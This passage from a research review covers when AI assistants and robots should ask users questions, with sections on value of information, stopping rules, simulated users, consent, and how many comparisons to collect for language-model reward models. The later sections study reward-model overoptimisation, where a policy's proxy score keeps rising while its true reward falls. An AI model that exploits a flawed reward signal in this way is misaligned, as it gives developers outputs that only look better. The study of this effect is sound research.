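| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 2% | 0% |

The assistants could usually solve the problem once they knew the facts, but they often failed to discover them. Asking more questions did not fix this. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions, which covered 24% of the important facts and 21% of the controls.

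Asking about a control fact isn't always a mistake, however. Before asking when the second vehicle must return, the assistant doesn't know that the answer will be 10:40, which doesn't affect the routes. An answer of 9:00 might have changed them. The regret usually compares only the records with the truth and ignores other answers the operator might have given, so the control figures probably make the assistants' questions look somewhat worse than they were. The high losses don't depend on this comparison, and they show that the assistants missed facts they needed.

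Tang and colleagues suggest using the optimisation software to rank possible questions as well as score plans. An assistant could then calculate which answers would change its plan, instead of relying on which questions a language model rates as important.

### Probabilities, possibilities and prices

Overconfidence makes an assistant stop asking too soon. Suppose a user has an 80% chance of wanting the morning flight and a 20% chance of wanting the evening one. The right booking is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking carries a penalty of 0.05. Asking raises the expected value by 0.20, or 0.15 after the penalty. If the assistant puts the chance of the morning flight at 95%, asking appears to gain only 0.05, which the penalty cancels. The assistant then books the morning flight without asking and gives up 0.15 on average.

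Research cited by *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found that language models mostly report confidence between 80% and 100%, and mostly in multiples of 5. In the flight example, rounding 93% up to 95% is enough to stop the assistant from asking. Dong and colleagues found that their models' stated confidence roughly matched their accuracy on animals, but less so on diagnoses. They checked only the probability of the most likely possibility, but the value of a question also depends on the probabilities of the others. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) argues that confidence should match accuracy at every turn of a conversation. A stopping rule needs this because it uses a new set of probabilities after each answer.

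The calculation also leaves out any possibility the model has not listed. If every interpretation on its list is a flight to London in England, asking which country the user means has a calculated value of zero, and a user who wants London, Ontario gets the wrong ticket. The animal and medical tests avoided this problem by giving the assistant a complete list. REVOIR generates its own five interpretations, although it can replace them as the conversation continues. An occasional open question could reveal a missing possibility, but the calculation can't measure how much that is worth.

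Asking a model directly whether something is worth finding out is not a good substitute. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) had 11 models judge whether 142 arguments were worth pursuing for each of 71 debate topics. The judgments of most pairs of models had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.60. De Lima and Yang also point out that value of information requires a specific decision, which an open-ended interview may not have.

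Measuring the burden of an interruption takes more than assigning a fixed penalty to each question. REVOIR penalizes a message only when it exceeds a word limit. That accounts for reading and writing, but a short question that breaks someone's concentration carries no penalty. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses separate penalties for notifying the user, taking the user's time to answer and delaying the task.

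Separating these costs can change when the assistant should ask. An assistant with other work to do may do better by asking early and doing that work while it waits. It may also be able to find the answer itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that old records contain the answer and, if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance, so after a few failures it makes sense to ask.

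When several assistants share one user, answering one question delays the answers to the others. Wang and colleagues proved that scoring each task separately cannot always identify the right question to answer first. In simulations, their method, which estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other, reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. It assumes the user's answers are always correct.

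Waiting can also make an answer less useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave assistants missing information at set points in a task. On one set of tasks, learning the goal after 10% of the work raised the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded from 40% to 78%. Learning it after 30% of the work raised the chance only to 50%, and learning it after 70% did not help. Missing input data remained useful for longer. An assistant that considers only how much a question interrupts the user could therefore postpone it until the answer is almost useless.

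### How far simulated users can be trusted

The scores from Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't measure how live users react to being asked. Simulated users make large tests practical, but they differ from people in ways that affect how much a question helps and how much it burdens the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong.

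People also give less complete corrections than an ordinary simulator does. After a wrong plan in Ask2Decide, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of the simulator's. If users often say only "that's wrong", acting first and waiting for a correction is less attractive than it looks in a simulation. Tang and colleagues used 79 sessions with 19 people to build a more realistic simulator, which left out the fact in 48% of such replies. Planning results were similar with people and with either simulator, although the sample is too small to rule out moderate differences.

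Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an assistant's success rate also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Compared with tests with people in four countries, simulations underestimated performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulator against people reading recorded conversations. The simulator and the readers agreed on whether the answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. But the readers accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulator rejected, so real users might correct the assistant less often. The researchers also made the simulated user give replies such as "just go with your best guess" 20% of the time, and REVOIR kept most of its advantage. These checks support the comparison between methods, but they don't show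 how much a question burdens a busy person.

### Preferences and permission

An assistant may be certain what a user wants and still need to ask before acting. "Would you prefer the morning flight?" is a question about preferences, and the assistant can skip it if the answer is predictable. "May I charge your card?" is a request for permission, which the assistant doesn't have until the user agrees, even if they almost certainly would.

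*Proactive Service Agents* treats permission as a limit on the available options instead of another disadvantage to weigh. The assistant records which actions the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when. Only verified consent or withdrawal changes the record. If the user accepted the last five bookings, the model can raise its estimate that they would accept a sixth, but the record stays the same.

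Suppose the assistant is sure that buying a ticket would be worth 0.8 to the user, and that asking first would reduce that value by 0.05. The answer would reveal nothing new about the user's preferences, so the information is worth zero, and the ordinary rule would be to buy the ticket without asking. If buying requires permission, the assistant's best option without asking is to do nothing, which is worth 0. A "yes" would allow the purchase, so asking is worth 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. If the ticket were worth only 0.03, the assistant should neither ask nor buy.

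If a lack of permission were treated as a penalty, a large enough benefit could outweigh it. *Proactive Service Agents* also rules out actions whose chance of causing severe harm exceeds a set limit, even if the user has authorised them.

An assistant can also have permission to act without knowing what the user prefers. A user who lets an assistant spend up to $300 on a flight has not said which flight they want, so it may still be worth asking. If the user then chooses one that costs $340, the assistant knows what they prefer but needs permission to spend the extra $40.

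## When the answers define a reward function for planning

Booking a flight is a single choice, but a robot that clears a table or a program that divides computing power between servers has to act many times, and each action affects what happens next. Each option is then a policy, and the user's preferences are rewards for everything that could happen along the way.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. Its dynamics are the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, which depend only on the current state and action. A reward *r*(*s*, *a*) measures how good it is to take action *a* in state *s*. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward 20 steps away counts 36% as much as an immediate one.

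The value of a policy is

V = Σ *f*(*s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*, *a*),

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s* on average, with later visits discounted. This has the same form as the additive model, with the frequencies as the scores and the rewards as the unknown weights. An analyst who knows the dynamics can calculate the frequencies without help, so the user only has to supply the rewards.

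*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. A robot collects food for a person and can make only four moves. The two routes worth considering both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one also collects the apple and the other the corn. Suppose the cherry and the pear could each be worth anything from 0 to 10 to the person, the apple 4 to 8 and the corn 5 to 7. The difference in value between the routes is the apple's value minus the corn's, so the robot can choose correctly without knowing what the cherry or the pear is worth.

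### Minimax regret when the options are policies

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) extends minimax regret from a list of options to policies. The analyst starts with upper and lower limits on every reward and narrows them with bound queries. As before, the interview ends when the minimax regret is low enough.

The difficulty is the number of policies. A problem with ten states and five actions has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, policies that always take the same action in the same state. Comparing every pair would take about 95 trillion linear programmes. Regan and Boutilier avoid this by building up a short list of the most damaging comparisons:

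1. The program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the rivals on the list, which may be empty at first.
2. It searches all the rewards that are still possible for the case in which this policy loses most to a rival.
3. If that loss is no larger than the one from step 1, the program has found the minimax regret. Otherwise it adds the new rival and its rewards to the list and returns to step 1.

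Step 2 is slow because an exact search needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Regan and Boutilier also tested a faster approximation, whose average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%. However, the approximation can only underestimate the regret, so a stopping rule based on it could end the interview too early. An analyst who uses it to choose questions should run the exact calculation before stopping.

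As in Boutilier and colleagues' best strategy, the program chooses a question based only on the recommended policy and its strongest rival. For each reward, it finds which of the two policies would collect it more often and multiplies that frequency by the width of the reward's remaining range. It then asks whether the reward with the largest product is above the midpoint of its range.

Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards and a simulated user who never made a mistake. The minimax regret reached zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The program found a nearly optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions and used the rest to prove that the policy was good.

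At the end, the ranges of possible rewards still added up to 67.8% of their original length. The program had asked no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few. A simpler strategy, which always halves the widest range, reduced the total to 15.6% but lowered the regret more slowly, because its questions were less useful for choosing a policy.

A second test involved a program that divides three units of computing power between two servers as demand changes. The problem has 90 states and 10 actions, which makes 900 rewards. To answer each question, a server has to run a long optimisation and simulation to work out what an allocation is worth to it. After 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the rewards, both the minimax regret and the true regret were almost zero. Questions aimed at the policy with the best worst-case value covered 68% of the rewards.

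For this larger problem they used the approximation, so the low minimax regret is an estimate and doesn't prove that the policy was good. Because they had set the rewards themselves, they could also calculate the true regret, which confirms that it was.

The program could still choose its questions better. In the food example, it would never ask about the pear, because neither route collects it. But both routes collect the cherry, which has a range of 10, so the program would ask about it twice before asking about the apple. Those answers can't affect the regret, because the cherry adds the same amount to both routes.

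### Stopping when a question gives too little information

Ten years later, *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a stopping rule for robots that learn from comparisons. The robot shows a person two trajectories (complete sequences of movements) and asks which one they prefer. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from an obstacle. The robot has to learn the weights, *ω*.

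The rule measures a question by its information gain:

I(*ω*; *q* | *Q*) = H(*ω*) − E[H(*ω* | *q*, *Q*)].

Here *Q* is the question, *q* is the answer and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question gives one bit of information if both answers are equally likely and the user never makes a mistake, and less otherwise.

Information gain also equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the user's uncertainty about it. It is therefore highest for questions whose answers are hard for the robot to predict but easy for the user to give. An older method, volume removal, does not account for the user's uncertainty. It might select a question that is hard for the user to answer, such as whether the robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, and it gives its highest possible score to a comparison of two identical trajectories.

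If *c*(*Q*) is the cost of a question, Bıyık and colleagues' theorem is that the robot should stop if and only if

max over *Q* of [I(*ω*; *q* | *Q*) − *c*(*Q*)] < 0.

This rule is myopic, but the theorem implies that looking further ahead would not change the decision. The proof relies on answers overlapping in what they reveal, so that several answers together reveal at most the sum of what each would reveal separately. If no single question reveals enough to be worth asking, then no list of questions does either. The value of information measured in utility lacks this property, as Boutilier's ring of outcomes showed.

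The proof requires the user's answers to be independent once the weights are fixed, question costs to be additive, and the robot to search all the available questions and have the right response model. It also compares stopping with a list of questions fixed in advance, whereas a real interviewer can choose the second question after hearing the first answer. For example, suppose a user cares about only one of two matters and answers at random about the other. Asking about either matter gives 0.5 bits. Asking which one they care about gives 0.53 bits if they answer correctly 90% of the time. If each question costs 0.6 bits, the robot stops immediately, even though asking which matter they care about, and then asking about that one, would give 1.43 bits for a cost of 1.2.

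The 2019 paper also argued that always choosing the most informative question works nearly as well as the best possible sequence of questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) drops that claim because information gain lacks the stronger property that such a guarantee needs when questions depend on earlier answers. The 2020 paper keeps the stopping theorem and its proof.

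The researchers tested the stopping rule on simulated users in four environments, including a driving task and a robot arm reaching past an obstacle. They had no measured cost for a question, so they used 100 simulated users to find the cost that would have ended each interview once the estimated weights had stopped improving. They then applied the average of these costs to 100 new simulated users. The new interviews ended close to the point that maximized total information minus total cost. This shows that a cost tuned on some simulated users works for similar ones, but the experiment did not test whether the questions were worth a person's time.

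They also ran a study with people, which compared two ways of choosing questions but did not test when to stop. Fifteen people took part in two simulated tasks and twelve worked with a physical robot. For each task, participants answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal. Participants rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

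### Information about the reward and information about the choice

Learning the weights accurately and choosing a good policy are different goals, as the food example shows. Suppose every value in each range is equally likely and the person never makes a mistake. The two routes have the same expected value, and the robot can ask one question before choosing.

| Question | Information about the rewards | Expected improvement in the chosen route |
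|---|---|---|
| Is the cherry worth at least 5? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Is the pear worth at least 5? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Is the apple worth at least 6? | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Is the corn worth at least 6? | 1 bit | 0.25 |

All four questions provide the same information gain. After learning that the cherry is worth at least 5, the robot can ask whether it is worth at least 7.5 and gain another bit, and it can continue this way forever. If the robot asks a question only when the gain exceeds a fixed threshold, it will keep asking forever when the threshold is below one bit and ask nothing when it is above one bit.

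The interviews in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations did finish, because the simulated users make more mistakes when two trajectories are close in value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison gives 0.72 bits if the difference in reward is equally likely to be +3 or −3, but only 0.016 bits if it is equally likely to be +0.3 or −0.3. As the robot narrows down the weights, the differences it still has to resolve become too small for the user to judge reliably. The robot then stops because the answers have become uninformative, though it may have been able to choose a good policy long before that.

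Subtracting a cost in minutes or money from a gain in bits also requires an exchange rate. No single rate is right, since a bit is worth 0.5 when it concerns the apple and nothing when it concerns the cherry. And if the person cared ten times as much about every food, a question about the apple would be worth 5 instead of 0.5 but would still give one bit. In practice, researchers tune the rate. For example, a comparison method in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) multiplies the cost of each request by a tuned factor β to make it comparable with information gain.

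Lindner and colleagues kept the idea of information gain but changed what the information is about. Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning, repeats four steps:

1. It draws several reward functions from the current posterior and finds a good policy for each. These are the policies that could plausibly be best.
2. It picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question that gives the most information about that difference.
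4. It updates the posterior with the answer.

In the food example, the cherry cancels out of the difference and the pear never enters it, so the robot asks only about the apple and the corn. If it can ask for exact ratings, it needs two questions instead of four.

The advantage was large in simulations where a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement, and the researchers measured the regret of the resulting policy after 20 ratings.

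| How the program chose its questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Most information about the choice | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Same, but updating the candidate policies only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions to learn about the whole reward function worked no better than choosing them at random. Those questions covered the entire corridor, while Lindner and colleagues' method first asked about the area near the start and moved on as the robot learned to move. In the swimming task, the method found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function.

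The results were more mixed in other tasks. In a simple driving task, the two kinds of information led to similar policies. In eight standard simulated tasks with neural-network reward models and 1,400 comparisons, the method learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few. The method also takes more computing because it has to keep finding new policies. Its corridor experiments ran for about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

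Learning about the whole reward can still be worthwhile if the robot will use it again. In a different kitchen, the best route might depend on the cherry. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be best for learning a reward that works in other environments, and suggest choosing questions for a range of environments. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines the information gain of feedback relative to a particular use of the reward, so the analyst has to specify that use before asking how much information is enough.

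Lindner and colleagues' program stops after a fixed number of questions or when the results have converged. They did not propose a rule that weighs the benefit of the next question against the burden of asking it. But the program can already sample possible rewards and find a good policy for each, which is enough to build a test of expected loss. Chajewska and colleagues used the same ingredients to decide when to end the prenatal interviews.

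### Stopping when a high regret is unlikely

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) bases a stopping rule directly on regret. The robot learns from a person's demonstrations of what to do. The response model assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate actions with a higher long-term value, but sometimes make errors. Inferring the rewards that would explain the demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning.

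Like a utility function, a reward function has no natural unit, so the researchers divide the regret by the difference between the best policy and one that acts at random:

normalised regret = (value of best policy − value of robot's policy) / (value of best policy − value of random policy).

If the best policy is worth 10, the robot's policy 8 and the random one 2, the normalised regret is 2/8, or 25%. After each demonstration, the robot takes the following steps:

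1. It finds the most probable reward function and the best policy for it.
2. It draws many other reward functions from the posterior and calculates the normalised regret of its policy under each.
3. It finds a level that the regret has only a 5% chance of exceeding.
4. If this level is at or below a threshold that the user has set, it stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

Step 3 allows for the limited number of samples. With 100 samples, the robot has to use the 99th-lowest regret to be 95% confident that the true level is no higher. The 95th-lowest is the natural estimate of that level, but it could easily be too low.

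Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones in four simulated environments, with thresholds from 10% to 50%. The first, a convergence rule, stops when the robot's policy has not changed for several demonstrations in a row. The second, a validation rule, sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the robot's policy matches all of them.

The convergence rule often stopped too early, because demonstrations similar to earlier ones can leave the policy unchanged. The validation rule judged when to stop about as accurately as the regret rule, but it needed at least a third more demonstrations in the two environments with a limited number of states, and many more in the two continuous ones. The convergence rule needed the fewest demonstrations in the limited-state environments, a median of 12% fewer than the regret rule, but it stopped too early more often.

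Older mathematical guarantees would have been useless here. One required 1,624,056 demonstrations in a small grid world to keep the regret below 10% with 95% confidence, because it has to hold whatever the demonstrator's rewards are. The newer limit uses a posterior, which is updated with what each demonstration reveals about those rewards, but it depends on the response model. In a test with deliberately bad demonstrations, the share of stops that came too early stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were bad.

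Eleven people then taught the robot in two of the environments, with a regret threshold of 30%. After the robot stopped, each person rated from 1 to 5 how well its policy matched what they had intended.

| Stopping rule | States demonstrated, grid world | Rating | States demonstrated, driving | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Convergence | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
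| Validation | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations in both environments. Participants also rated it highest, but with so few people the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from people than from the simulated teachers, which chose states at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative states. About 14% of people's demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in the driving task did not show the best action under the rewards they were meant to teach.

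This rule identifies when the robot is good enough, not when more teaching would waste the user's time. A 30% threshold allows a considerable loss, so the user might well prefer to continue if each demonstration takes only a few seconds. If each takes an hour, it might be better to accept a policy that misses the threshold.

### Conditions for success, and more recent work

The early methods worked in problems where the robot or analyst already knew how actions affect the world, or could easily find out. Without this knowledge, the analyst can't predict how often a policy would collect a reward, so knowing the reward is little help in evaluating the policy.

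*Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case without this knowledge. A program starts with old records, such as patients' treatments and outcomes, and can query a simulator. For each query, the program chooses the patient's condition and the stage of treatment, a model of a physician chooses the treatment, and the simulator returns the result. The program concentrates on situations that would help it tell the remaining plausible policies apart. In tests, it certified a nearly optimal policy with 3 to 22 times fewer queries than methods that spread queries evenly or tried to fill gaps in the records.

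Sometimes certification is impossible. If the physician model never chooses a certain treatment for a certain condition, more queries will add nothing to the information in the records about using that treatment for that condition. Zhang and colleagues call this the certification limit, and their program also stops there. These queries concern facts about the world, but preference interviews can have the same problem, as when an analyst keeps repeating a question that can't settle the choice. A stopping rule therefore needs a way to end the interview without certifying the choice, and the analyst should report whether the choice was certified.

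Another condition was that there were few unknown rewards, or that a few features determined them. Regan and Boutilier had at most 900 rewards, and Bıyık and colleagues' tasks had about six features or fewer. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) examines a simulated human–robot system with more outcomes to learn about. Predicting the user's preferences with an error of 10% took 958 questions chosen at random, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a method that concentrated on comparisons near the boundary between preferring one outcome and the other. According to the paper, information gain can favour parts of the problem where the model has little data and its predictions disagree.

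Simplifying the reward doesn't necessarily help. In the same study, a linear reward model never reached the 10% standard under the best questioning method, while a more flexible model kept improving. An analyst using the linear model could have kept asking questions indefinitely without reaching that standard.

Two recent papers bound the regret of the recommended policy instead of the error in the reward. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that its method finds the best policy with high probability as the number of feedback rounds grows. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) shows that regret falls roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*T*), where *T* is the number of comparisons and *d* measures how varied the available policies are. Halving the regret therefore takes about four times as many comparisons,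 and if *d* doubles, reaching the same regret takes about twice as many. The paper also proves that no way of choosing questions can improve on this rate in the worst case.

Finally, the rules of Bıyık, Lindner and Trinh and their colleagues all need a posterior that reflects what the user has and has not revealed. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, show how that posterior can be wrong when a robot combines demonstrations with comparisons. A user teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee might keep the mug away from a laptop but not think much about how close it comes to people. The robot may then form a firm but mistaken belief about how much the user cares about distance from people, and use its first questions to correct that belief.

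The robot looks for features that the teacher controlled inconsistently and discards what it had inferred about them, but keeps what it learned about the others. When it asks the user to compare two trajectories, it explains which features to consider. In simulations where the robot could ask only a few questions, starting from the corrected beliefs improved the results by up to 30.8%. In a study with people, the correction and the explanations each helped the robot recover the intended reward.

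Merker and colleagues still choose questions by how much information they give about the reward, and do not propose a stopping rule. But their finding matters for Trinh and colleagues' rule, which calculates regret from a posterior based on demonstrations. A robot that mistakes a person's inattention for indifference could calculate low regret and stop asking for demonstrations while still carrying the coffee too close to people.

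## How many comparisons to collect before training a language model

The robots in those studies had only a few weights to learn and could ask one question at a time. Developers of language models usually buy comparisons by the thousand, to fit a reward model with millions or billions of parameters. How many they need depends on how hard they will then optimise the language model for the reward model's score.

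Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both vary equally from one response to another. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward. Picking the higher-scoring of two responses raises the true reward by 0.40σ on average, and picking the highest-scoring of 100 raises it by 1.77σ. A perfect reward model would add another 0.17σ with two responses and 0.73σ with 100. A developer who picks from 100 responses therefore gains about four times as much from better data as one who picks from two.

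### Measuring how far a policy has moved

For one prompt, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new policy π from the reference policy π_ref is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(*y*) × log(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*)),

where the sum covers every response *y* and the logarithm is natural. If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and the new policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37. If the new policy always gives the first response, it is log 2, or 0.69.

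Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. The language model writes *N* responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The standard formula for the resulting divergence is

KL = log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*.

The divergence is 0.19 for two responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.0 for 8,192. Each additional unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many responses.

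### How the true reward rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a policy is optimised against a learned reward model. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the large one to measure the true reward.

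The true reward rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

- best-of-N selection: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*).

Here α and β depend on the reward model and its data. For example, in best-of-N selection with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward peaks at a divergence of 4, with a gain of 1, and falls back to its starting level at a divergence of 16. If better data halved β, the peak would move to 16, with a gain of 2, so the amount of optimisation that yields no gain with the original data would become optimal.

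Gao and colleagues show that independent, normally distributed errors make the score exaggerate the improvement, but the true reward still rises with the score. A fall in the true reward requires another kind of error, such as very high scores for responses unlike any in the training data.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data improved results and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many comparisons raised the true reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not raise it. The researchers found no clean formula for how α and β change with the amount of data.

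They also found that reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-N selection for the same improvement. A budget that works for one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in response quality with three such methods. When the limit on divergence was loose, most runs were at their best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. A trained model's accuracy at predicting people's preferences was also a poor guide to the quality of its responses. A developer who stops collecting comparisons because accuracy has levelled off may therefore be relying on the wrong measure.

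### A limit that depends on both data and divergence

Aouad and colleagues supply a formula for the role of data, using a simplified model of the problem:

- Each possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
- Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability *p*.
- The developer chooses *M* pairs of responses without knowing their rewards or the future prompts, and learns which response in each pair people prefer.
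- For a new prompt, the policy picks a suitable response. Its average divergence from a reference policy, which ignores the rewards and so earns μ on average, can be at most *K*.

The average gain over the reference policy then can't exceed

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so neither more data nor a larger divergence budget can make up for a shortage of the other.

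The number *p* describes how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If *p* is 1, every response suits every prompt, so everything the developer has learned is useful for the next prompt. With 600 comparisons and a large budget, the limit is 3.77σ in this case. If *p* is 0.01, only one response in 100 is relevant, and the limit drops to 2.26σ. *p* is a simplification, and a developer can't look up its value. The experiments don't measure it either.

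The data limit comes from the number of responses compared. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* suit the new prompt. The developer has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of about 2*pM* random draws from a normal distribution.

A standard calculation limits how good the best draw can be. For any positive number *t*, its expected gain is at most

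log(1 + 2*pM*)/*t* + *t*σ²/2.

Minimizing this over *t* gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)). For the divergence budget, a similar argument gives *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2, whose minimum is σ√(2*K*). The policy must satisfy both limits, so the lower one applies.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the limit. The developer takes about √(2*M*) responses and compares every pair to get a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy picks the highest-ranked suitable response from a random group small enough to stay within the budget. When *M* and *K* are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. If people sometimes choose the worse response, the developer can rank responses by the share of comparisons they win, and the gain still grows in the same way.

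They conclude that *K* should grow in step with log(*pM*). A slower increase wastes some of the data, and a faster one risks over-optimisation. The table gives the limit, in units of σ, when *p* is 1.

| Comparisons | *K* = 5 | *K* = 8 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.16 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| 6,000 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 4.47 | 4.84 |
| 300,000 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 4.47 | 5.16 |

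The theory predicts the reward much more precisely than the number of comparisons. With a budget of 5 and *p* = 1, the data limit equals the budget limit at 74 comparisons, but the ranking method needs about 11,000 to make full use of the budget. With a budget of 8, the numbers are about 1,500 and 4.4 million. The true requirement could be anywhere in between, so a developer has to measure it.

### Testing the formula

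In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true rewards. Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public dataset of conversations and had a language model write 600 responses to each. They paired the responses to make 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. The larger training sets covered more prompts, with the same number of comparisons for each.

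The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each. They also tested tilting, which increases the probability of high-scoring responses, as training with a KL penalty ideally would. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest true reward reached at any amount of optimisation, and fitted curves of the form *a* + *b* × *f*(*M*). The table shows R², the share of the variation in reward that each curve explains.

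| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log *M* | log *M* | √*M* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Always correct | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | 33.6% reversed | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | 33.6% reversed | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Always correct | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

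The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but they are less decisive between √log *M* and log *M*. √log *M* fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models when the labels were correct, but log *M* fitted slightly better for the smallest model when a third of the labels were reversed.

The difference between the two curves matters little when deciding whether to stop. Suppose they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons. Collecting 100 times as many, or 30 million, would then add 59% of the improvement gained between 600 and 300,000 according to the √log *M* curve, and 74% according to the log *M* curve.

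The formula fitted even though it assumes normally distributed rewards, and the rewards were not normally distributed on the four prompts that the researchers examined. It remains untested with labels from people, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and in cases where the developer can choose later comparisons in response to earlier ones.

Choosing pairs adaptively could find a much better response with the same number of comparisons. If all answers are correct, 600 comparisons are enough to compare every pair among about 34 responses, the best of which is about 2.1σ above average. A knockout tournament with 600 comparisons would find the best of 601 responses, which is about 3.1σ above average.

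The experiments also assume that the developer knows when to stop optimising. The researchers found each peak by checking the 70-billion-parameter model, but a real developer would need human judgements to find it.

### When the next comparison is no longer worth its price

The formula has a consequence for stopping that the paper doesn't draw, so the following numbers are an illustration. Suppose *p* is 1 and the divergence budget is too large to matter. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from 3.77σ to 5.16σ, so 500 times as much data buys a 37% increase. One more comparison raises the limit by about

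σ / (*M*√(2 log(1 + 2*M*))),

which is 0.00044σ after 600 comparisons and 0.00000065σ after 300,000.

The gain from each comparison falls roughly as 1/*M* but never reaches zero, because the next comparison could always include a response better than any the developer has seen. A rule that stops only when no further answer could matter would therefore never stop. A rule based on expected loss has a similar problem, since some untested response is almost certainly far better than the best one found so far.

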